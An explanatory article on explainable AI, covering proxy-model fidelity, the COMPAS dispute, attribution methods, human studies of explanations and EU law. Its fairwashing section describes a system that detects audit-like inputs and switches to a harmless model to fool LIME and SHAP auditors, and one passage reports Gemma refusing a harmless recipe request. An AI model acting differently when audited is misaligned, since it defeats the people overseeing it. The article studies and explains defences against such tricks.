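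Work from 2026 no longer requires the proxy to match the original model on every input. Yajima and Matsui require agreement only on inputs that resemble the data, and Akkerman and colleagues further limit it to those where the original forest gives one output with high confidence. Both changes leave more room to simplify the proxy, and for most purposes it doesn't matter if the proxy is wrong about an applicant who could not exist.

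All of these guarantees depend on seeing inside the model, because the programs need its thresholds as input. Someone with only query access can test a proxy on as many inputs as they like, but if the features are continuous, they can never rule out a disagreement somewhere between the points they tried.

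## How can one tell whether a proxy is faithful?

People usually check a proxy by measuring its fidelity. A low score shows that the proxy is unfaithful. A high score is weaker evidence, because it can hide failures on particular groups of cases and on inputs nobody tested, and it doesn't show that the proxy and the original model rely on the same features.

### What a fidelity score leaves out

A fidelity score is an average, so it can be high even when the proxy fails for a whole group of people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition, and a proxy agrees with a diagnostic model on every patient except those 50. Its fidelity would be 95% overall but 0% for patients with the condition. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that explanation methods may work better for some groups of people than for others.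 Reporting fidelity separately for each group helps, but someone has to think of the right groups first, and the scores for small groups are imprecise.

A high average fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If the black box classifies 95% of patients as healthy, a proxy that classifies everyone as healthy has 95% fidelity but doesn't explain how the black box distinguishes between patients. We should therefore compare any fidelity score with the score for always giving the most common output.

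Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that 90% fidelity is too low for high-stakes decisions. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, she says, people can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either. Someone with query access can answer part of this objection by running each case through the proxy and the black box and discarding the explanation when their outputs differ, but this doesn't show whether the remaining explanations give the right reasons.

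A fidelity score also depends on which inputs people test. Suppose a proxy matches a bank's black box on 300 cases drawn at random from the bank's files. If the two models disagreed on 1% of such cases, they would match on all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the proxy's fidelity on such cases is probably above 99%. But if the files contain hardly any students, the 300 matches are almost no evidence of how well the proxy will match the black box when the bank starts lending to students.

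A proxy that relies on the wrong feature, like the one that used an applicant's district instead of income, can be hard to catch. Suppose a hospital's black box refers patients for a test if they are over 65, and the proxy refers them if they are retired. If the two rules agree on 98% of records, the proxy has 98% fidelity. In a file of 1,000 patients, only the 20 on whom the rules disagree can reveal the mistake. If the black box is so complicated that any short proxy gets 50 cases wrong, those 20 are easy to overlook. An explainer with query access can test for the mistake by changing only a patient's retirement status and checking whether the black box's decision changes.

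### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over a proxy's reasons concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates the score from the answers to 137 questions and keeps the method secret.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains why the news organization ProPublica studied the score from outside. Courts were increasingly using such scores. A 2013 review of 19 risk assessment methods had found that most had been tested in only one or two US validation studies, often by their developers. The US Attorney General had asked the Sentencing Commission to study possible bias, but the commission said it was not doing so. ProPublica also pointed out that because the calculations were secret, neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing racial disparities in the scores.

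ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 of them. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, in this case the probability that a defendant got a medium or high score. The features were race, sex, age group, number of prior crimes, type of charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

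For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior crimes and does not reoffend, the formula gives a total of −1.526, which converts to a probability of 18%. For a black man who is otherwise the same, the total is 0.477 higher and the probability is 26%. The second probability is 1.45 times the first, which is how ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

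The regression is a readable model fitted to a black box's outputs, so Rudin treats it as a proxy. She objects that the regression's dependence on race doesn't show that COMPAS depends on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a proxy that gets the effect of age slightly wrong can use race to make up for the error. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, conclude more generally that variables important to an explanation model are not always important to the black box.

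Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the score and found evidence that it is not linear in age, contrary to Northpointe's documentation. People with no criminal history before their current arrest should get the lowest possible score for their age, so if the documentation were right, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line. For the general score, they instead fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 from then until 50, and 0.021 afterwards.

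They subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. The best of their four methods had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. For every model that used race, they found one that did almost as well without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once we account for age and criminal history.

This doesn't settle the matter either. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked many of the questionnaire answers and that only Northpointe could verify their hypotheses. Their charge that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age also doesn't quite fit the published regression, which sorts people into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). But a weaker form of the objection still holds because the groups are coarse. In the reconstruction, the score for violent crime falls by about 0.7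 points between ages 19 and 24, although the regression treats both as the same age. If black defendants tend to be younger than white defendants within the same age group, the estimated effect of race will include some of the effect of age.

Examining all the proxies that fit about equally well, which researchers call a Rashomon set, is better than arguing over one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the cases and dividing the error after shuffling by the error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. Among good proxies for COMPAS, the ratio for race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, so some good proxies relied on neither feature and others relied on them moderately. We cannot tell from the fit to the scores which of these proxies resembles COMPAS.

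*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) reports a similar pattern in models that predict reoffending from the Broward County data. Some good models don't use race, and race tends to matter only in models that make little use of prior crimes. This illustrates how one feature can stand in for another. But these models predict reoffending rather than the COMPAS score, so they are not direct evidence about how Northpointe calculates the score.

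ProPublica's regression is easier to defend as a description of how scores differ between groups than as an account of the formula that produces them. ProPublica itself reported that race is not one of the 137 questions. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would prevent much of the confusion.

ProPublica's other main finding, which does not depend on a proxy, is that among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had medium or high scores. Rudin and colleagues object that this comparison ignores age and criminal history, and that a model based only on age would be just as unfair by the same standard. This disagreement is about what fairness requires, so a more faithful proxy would not resolve it.

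### Same answers, different reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked in *Surrogate Fidelity* whether researchers can learn about a closed language model, whose internals a company keeps private, by studying an open one. They measured how often models that agree on answers also agree on what those answers depend on. The open model is a stand-in, although nobody trained it to imitate the closed model and it is far too large to read like a decision tree.

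The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its main test used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that each come with a passage of text. For each of 3,270 prompts, the researchers recorded the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no". Then they deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. A large change means the model's answer depends on the deleted sentence.

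Chlenski and colleagues compared pairs of models using *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's. The median across pairs was 0.718 for the log-odds, but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. The models' reasons did overlap, since randomly shuffling the effects gave only 0.175. Random variation between runs can't explain the limited overlap, because repeated measurements gave at least 0.913. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168.

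They add an important qualification. If two models usually answer correctly, both will have high log-odds when the true answer is "yes" and low log-odds when it is "no". This alone produces a high *r*², even if the models' confidence varies quite differently among the questions with the same answer. Splitting the questions by their true answer made most of the gap disappear, and keeping only questions that both models answered correctly reversed it:

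| Questions compared | Median *r*² for log-odds | Median *r*² for effects of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "No", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

So the headline figures show that shared correct answers can make two models look more alike than they are, but not that models always agree more on answers than on reasons. Shared correct answers can also make a simpler proxy look more like the original model than it is, because any two accurate models must agree on most cases, whatever features they use.

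A proxy's average accuracy can also hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o and checked whether it identified the sentence in a passage that mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

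Looking inside the models didn't solve the problem either. Attention, the internal weights that govern how a model combines information from different parts of a text, was very similar across the open models, with a median *r*² of 0.904. But one model's attention predicted almost nothing about how deleting sentences affected another model (0.002). These results cover tasks with a fixed set of answers, and they leave out the GPT-5 and Claude families, which don't give users the probabilities the method needs.

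### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

Some explanations are too vague to test by comparing outputs. Rudin shows two heat maps of the parts of a photograph that a network uses, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so a reader could not tell from them which label the network chose.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn this complaint into a test. If an explanation really describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to calculate the model's predictions from it. They applied the test to four methods:

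- Partial dependence sets a feature to some value in every record, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for many values gives a curve.
- Accumulated local effects builds a similar curve from small changes to a feature, so it avoids most of the unrealistic combinations that partial dependence creates.
- SHAP starts from the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, and divides this difference among the features.
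- LIME fits a linear formula around each case.

SHAP, a feature attribution method, gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Selbæk and Hammer turned the contributions from SHAP and LIME into curves by averaging them over cases with similar values of the feature. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read one number off each feature's curve and added the numbers. They fitted only a constant, so a learning algorithm could not make up for a poor explanation.

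They scored the rebuilt predictions with *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predictions no better than the model's average output. On 13 real datasets and four types of black box, SHAP scored 0.798, accumulated local effects 0.713, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. When they shuffled the values along each curve, all four scores fell below zero, so the test responds to what the explanation contains. LIME scored low largely because its contributions were too small, and rescaling its curves raised its score to 0.762.

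Whether SHAP or partial dependence does better depends on whether the features are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best summary that treats each feature separately. Five of their nine synthetic designs have independent features, and on all five SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP did better on 12 of 13, by 0.096 on average.

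We can see why with the black box *x*1·*x*2 when both features average zero. The partial dependence curve for *x*1 is flat because any fixed value of *x*1 times an average of zero is zero, and the curve for *x*2 is flat for the same reason. If the features are independent, no other pair of separate curves can fit the black box better, since the effect of each feature depends entirely on the other.

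Now suppose that *x*1 and *x*2 are always equal in the data. The partial dependence curves stay flat, but the black box's output on every case in the data is *x*1². SHAP divides the credit equally between the two features, so its curves rebuild the output as ½*x*1² + ½*x*2², which matches the black box exactly on the data. But at (1, −1), the rebuilt prediction is 1 and the black box gives −1. A perfect score on correlated data doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes the black box outside that data.

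Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged explanations on purpose and counted how often each measure gave the intact version a better score. Random guessing would pick the intact version 50% of the time.

| Measure | What it checks | Right when noise damages the explanation | Right when shuffling damages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions match the effect of replacing features with their averages | 98.7% | 99.8% |
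| Rebuilt predictions | Whether the explanation reproduces the model's outputs | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Whether attributions predict the effect of small random changes | 88.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Whether a few features get most of the attribution | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | Whether the attribution is concentrated instead of spread out | 33.3% | 28.3% |

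The noise in this table is about as large as the variation in the curve. The sparseness and complexity metrics usually gave the damaged explanation a better score. Random noise tends to exaggerate a few features, which makes an explanation look more concentrated. Infidelity scored noisy explanations worse than the originals, but it usually gave better scores to shuffled curves, which keep the sizes of the effects and assign them to the wrong feature values.

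The difference between Selbæk and Hammer's measure and faithfulness correlation was not statistically significant, and they don't claim that theirs is better. They also note that damaging the explanations in another way might change the order. But a measure that scores a shuffled explanation higher than an intact one can't be a reliable test of faithfulness.

### What attributions can't tell us about nearby cases

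People often read attributions as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed. If income has a positive attribution, for example, they may infer that a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail badly for a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

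These methods are complete, which means that the attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output on a baseline set of cases. They are also linear, so if a model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model.

Completeness can require the same attribution for two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in a feature. Suppose an applicant earns €40,000 and the baseline income is €20,000. Model A's approval probability rises steadily from 0.3 at €20,000 to 0.7 at €40,000 and keeps rising. Model B's rises from 0.3 at €20,000 to 0.9 at €30,000, then falls to 0.7 at €40,000 and keeps falling. If income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for both models. Yet earning slightly more would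 help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any kind of local behaviour a user might want to distinguish, provided the models are flexible enough, as neural networks of moderate size usually are. Suppose a user adopts a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the output falls as income rises. By the theorem, the rule's guaranteed rate of correct detections can't be higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms, so someone who ignored the attribution and guessed at random could do as well.

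This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that attributions are useless for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

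These results are compatible with SHAP's good score in Selbæk and Hammer's test, which measures whether SHAP's contributions, averaged over many cases, can reproduce the model's outputs across a dataset. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether the attribution for one case shows what would happen if one of its features changed. An explanation can do well at the first task and badly at the second, so people need to decide what they want to know before they choose a test.

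Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering the question directly by changing the feature and querying the model again. This is reliable but can take many queries. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a fairly smooth model's sensitivity to a group of ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

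### Proxies built to mislead

A company may also want its proxy to be unfaithful. Fairwashing means using an explanation to make a model look fairer than it is. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces the formal study of the problem to 2019 work on proxies that closely imitate an unfair model but appear fair. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) explains that someone building a proxy can optimize it for both fidelity and apparent fairness.

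Suppose a bank receives applications from 100 men and 100 women, and its black box refuses 30 of the men and 40 of the women. A proxy copies every decision, except that it accepts 10 of the women the black box refused. The proxy has 95% fidelity, but it looks even-handed because it refuses 30 people in each group.

An auditor could notice that this proxy's fidelity is 100% for men and only 90% for women. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking* describes such gaps as a possible sign of fairwashing, though an honest but imperfect proxy will also have some. A careful cheat could avoid the gap by using a proxy that accepts 5 of the refused women and refuses 5 of the accepted men. That proxy refuses 35 people in each group and has 95% fidelity for both. An auditor who has the bank's real decisions can count the refusals and see the disparity, but one who has only the proxy and its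 fidelity scores would miss it.

Another trick deceives people who build the proxy themselves. Many of the altered cases that LIME and some versions of SHAP send to the black box look unlike real ones. In 2020 work described in the survey, Slack and colleagues built a system that used a biased model for real people but switched to a harmless one when it detected an artificial case, which was probably part of an audit. LIME and SHAP then produced explanations that made the system look fair. A fidelity test on the same artificial cases would not expose the trick, because the proxy matches the system's behaviour on them.

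One defence is to judge explanations using only realistic cases. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduces a measure called AXE, which checks whether the features an explanation ranks as most important are enough to predict the model's outputs. AXE predicts each output from the most similar cases in the data, so it does not query the model with artificial ones. If a model discriminates by race and the explanation lists only harmless features, those features should predict the model's outputs poorly.

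*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that, in a reproduction of the 2020 attack, AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the misleading ones. AXE would probably be less reliable when a harmless feature nearly coincides with the protected one, because either feature would then predict the outputs about equally well.

No known defence against fairwashing works in every case. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking* concludes from earlier research that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated in general. The survey cites a proof that detecting some forms of it is computationally very hard. It also reports that fairwashing remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, if auditors rely on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

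## What makes an explanation comprehensible to a person?

A faithful proxy is useless to someone who can't understand it. Researchers usually estimate how comprehensible a proxy is from its size, but experiments with people show that size is only a rough guide. They also show that finding an explanation satisfying, being able to predict the model's behavior with it, and making better decisions with it are separate outcomes, and one does not guarantee the others.

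### Size as a stand-in

The size of a tree is its number of nodes, the size of a rule set is its number of rules or conditions, and the size of a linear formula is its number of non-zero weights. The main advantage of size is that it's easy to compute. A program that compares thousands of candidate proxies needs a complexity score for each one and can't wait for people to rate them. Size also doesn't depend on who measures it, whereas comprehensibility varies from reader to reader.

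Size is clearly a sensible measure of comprehensibility in extreme cases. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that it is hard to imagine anyone finding a tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as a tree of 5. They also cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But one item can combine several pieces of information. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember for a reader who recognizes three US agencies, the CIA, FBI and NSA. The number of items in an explanation therefore depends partly on what its reader already knows.

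Explanations of equal size can also take different amounts of work to follow. A decision tree with 15 questions might have four levels, so that a reader answers only four for any case. Or it might be one long branch, where some cases require answering all 15.

Layout also affects how well people understand an explanation. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of presenting a classifier. Lage and colleagues report that, on a credit-scoring task, people preferred decision tables, which are grids that list combinations of conditions with the output for each, and answered more accurately with them. A table and a tree can express the same decisions, so counting conditions would not predict this result. However, an earlier study of games found that people preferred trees to tables, so the best layout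 probably depends on the task.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a rule set require the most effort from readers. They wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one property at a time. They invented the subject matter, choosing meals or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results come from people who could already use such rules fairly well. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

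The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added to the time for a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicine version | Meal version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

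A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once, such as "rainy, or windy and cold". By these figures, one more concept takes a reader as much time as five or six more lines. Repetition had no statistically significant effect, and the effects of lines and terms were significant in only one of the two versions. A program that minimizes the total number of conditions gives all of these equal weight, so it may shorten a rule set in ways that hardly help the reader.

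Naming a concept and defining it separately made people slower than spelling it out wherever it occurred. Lage and colleagues expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. Each question concerned a different alien, so participants had little chance to get used to a named concept. A name that people use for years might be worth the effort of learning, but this experiment couldn't show that.

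None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. Questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

### Predicting the model

An explanation makes a model simulatable if it enables a person to predict the model's outputs. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) prefer to ask whether a person can answer "what if" questions about changes to the input. For example, a linear formula might rate the mood of a text by adding up weights for thousands of words. Calculating the total by hand would be tedious, but anyone can look up a single word's weight to see how deleting that word would change the rating.

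This result probably differs from the finding that "what if" questions were harder because the explanations took different forms. To answer a "what if" question, a reader needs one weight from a linear formula but may have to work through a rule set twice, once for the original case and once for the changed one.

Simulatability tests can easily overstate how well people understand a model. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so people who see it can read off the model's prediction. Knowledge of the subject can also inflate scores. If a model is right 83% of the time, someone who always knows the true answer will predict its output correctly 83% of the time, even with no idea how it works.

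Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that classified people's incomes as above or below $50,000. The networks were right on exactly half of the selected cases, so knowing the true answers didn't help.

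In the "new case" test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the network's outputs for other cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the "edited case" test, they saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations, although practice may also have helped.

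The study tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation. Anchor finds a short rule that almost guarantees the output near a given case. The prototype method shows the most similar known example, and the decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The last kind is a composite of LIME and these three. The table gives the change in correct predictions, in percentage points, and groups the same responses both by subject and by type of test.

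| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. Only two of the improvements in the table are statistically significant, LIME's on incomes and the prototype method's on edited cases. Even these are uncertain, because each way of sorting the responses involves ten comparisons. If no method worked, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold. The margins of error are about 8 to 13 points, so some of the other methods may help even though their improvements weren't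 significant.

One film review shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The network rated the review positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" almost guaranteed a positive rating. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", the rating became negative. The rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help students predict the rating of the edited version. For that, they needed to know which words the positive rating depended on, rather than which word was enough to produce it.

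### Deciding with the model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can read a model also make better use of it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Its simplest version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

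In the first experiment, one group saw this two-feature formula and another saw a formula with eight features. Two other groups were each given one of these models as a black box, so they saw its predictions but not its formula, and a fifth group had no model. All groups saw the same apartments, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for nearly all of them, so the four groups with a model differed only in how it was presented.

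People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. On average, the model's predictions were more accurate than those of the people who adjusted them.

The experiment also included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the two extra bathrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who had a black box. The second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same results.

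The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people made their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth experiment, people didn't have to make an estimate beforehand, and the effect returned. It largely vanished again among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in a formula distract people from the apartment itself. The warning's effect fits this account, but the third experiment's result could also have occurred because people stay close to whatever figure they wrote down first.

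In the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature formula had the most information but were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than people who saw no formula.

The participants were members of the public doing one kind of task, so experts might do better. Transparency did help the researchers, who could design the apartment with three bathrooms because they had read the formula and noticed how much each bathroom adds to the predicted price. So a readable model can help someone who is looking for its faults, even if it doesn't help a busy person catch them case by case.

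*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of textual and visual explanations in a clinical setting, adds some evidence about how people read under time pressure. Participants averaged 36.0 seconds per case with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and images combined. They spent no more time when the explanation was wrong. This suggests that wrong explanations didn't make them stop and check, although they might also have recognized some errors quickly.

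### Liking an explanation

Asking people to rate an explanation is much easier than testing what they can do with it, but ratings are clearly not a substitute for a test. Hase and Bansal had students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output, and also tested whether the explanations improved the students' predictions of that output. For incomes, the composite explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved predictions by only 0.3 percentage points. A rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. There may therefore be a small relationship between ratings and correct predictions.

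Psychologists have found reasons why people's satisfaction with an explanation can be misleading. Weld and Bansal cite Lombrozo's finding that people preferred explanations with one cause to explanations with several, even when the ones with several were more probable. They also cite Koehler's finding that merely giving people an explanation of a claim makes them think the claim is more likely to be true. A designer who chooses the explanations that users rate highest may therefore end up with short, persuasive ones, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

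Ratings may still show how easy an explanation is to use. In the experiments with aliens, people mostly rated explanations as easier to use when they answered faster. But Lage and colleagues warn that answering faster also raised people's rate of pay, which may have influenced the ratings.

### Features that people understand

A short rule doesn't help if its terms mean nothing to the reader. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's income is below 40,000 and her "character" is too low. The rule has only two conditions, but unless the applicant knows how the bank measures character, she can't check the decision or do anything to change it.

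Rossberg and colleagues measure comprehensibility feature by feature. People answer eight or nine questions about how well they understand a feature, on a five-point scale, and the average is the feature's score. The researchers collected scores for features in two datasets, one on telephone customers who might change provider and one on smokers' body measurements. They took the ten features most useful for prediction, kept the five that people understood best, and trained models on those. They report that accuracy stayed high and that the resulting explanations look more understandable, but they have yet to test the explanations on users. The scale records how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they can use it.

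This approach suits someone who is building a new model and can choose its features. It is riskier for a proxy. If the black box relies on an obscure feature and the proxy uses a familiar one instead, the proxy will give the wrong reason.

### New words for machine concepts

A model may rely on a pattern that people have no word for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should then invent one. Their premise is that people and machines categorize the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human equivalent.

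Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give several reasons for inventing words. A word is shorter than a description, and people can combine it with other words. Words also tend to stay in use only if their level of detail is useful. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would rarely be useful, and a word like "thing" conveys almost nothing. Finally, using a new word helps people avoid wishful thinking. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a new label, to remind people that the unit's concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

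Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe any concept with existing words, but argue that this would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat its definition every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues also argue that the gap may widen as models improve, rather than close by itself, because a system that outperforms people may do so with ideas people lack. As evidence that people can learn such ideas, they cite four top chess players who learned new concepts from the program AlphaZero. The chess example doesn't show that naming the concepts would have helped.

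Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught new words to a language model called Gemma. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. They put each new word in requests and adjusted its numbers until the model gave the kind of response they wanted, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One of the new words stood for variety. Without the word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, and even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen target only about 20% of the time. With the word in the request, the guesses became much more varied.

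These words convey human concepts to the model. Only one experiment worked in the other direction, using a word for responses that Gemma itself rates as good. When asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave responses that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. When asked for the opposite kind of tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often the responses it scored lowest. This finding is informative, but ordinary English can express it well.

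In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about existing vocabulary more directly. They taught Gemma new words for seven kinds of answer and asked it what each word meant. Then they replaced the new word in the request with Gemma's description, or with a single synonym it had suggested. In the table, 0% means Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% means the behaviour in the training examples.

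| Kind of answer | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a description in ordinary words worked nearly as well as the new word. This supports the objection, at least for concepts that people already have. Frequent use of "like" was an exception, since Gemma's description captured only about a third of the effect.

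Some of Gemma's synonyms worked for no reason a person could see. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These synonyms show that a word can reliably control a model even when its ordinary meaning misleads people about its effect.

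Being able to control a model is therefore weak evidence that people understand the concept behind a word. To find out whether new words help people, researchers could choose a concept with no ordinary name and give one group examples labelled with a new word, another group a description, and a third group both. They could then test which group best predicts the model's behavior on new cases. The experiment with aliens suggests that a new word will slow people down at first, so the test should run long enough for them to get used to it.

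### What the law requires

European law also requires explanations to be both faithful and comprehensible. The Austrian phone customer had particular reason to want one because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not explaining the assessment to her. A court in Vienna then had to decide what such an explanation must contain. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) records that the Vienna court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in February 2022 and got an answer three years later.

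The Court held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a proxy that matches a company's decisions but relies on different features would probably not be enough. The explanation must also be comprehensible, meaning concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

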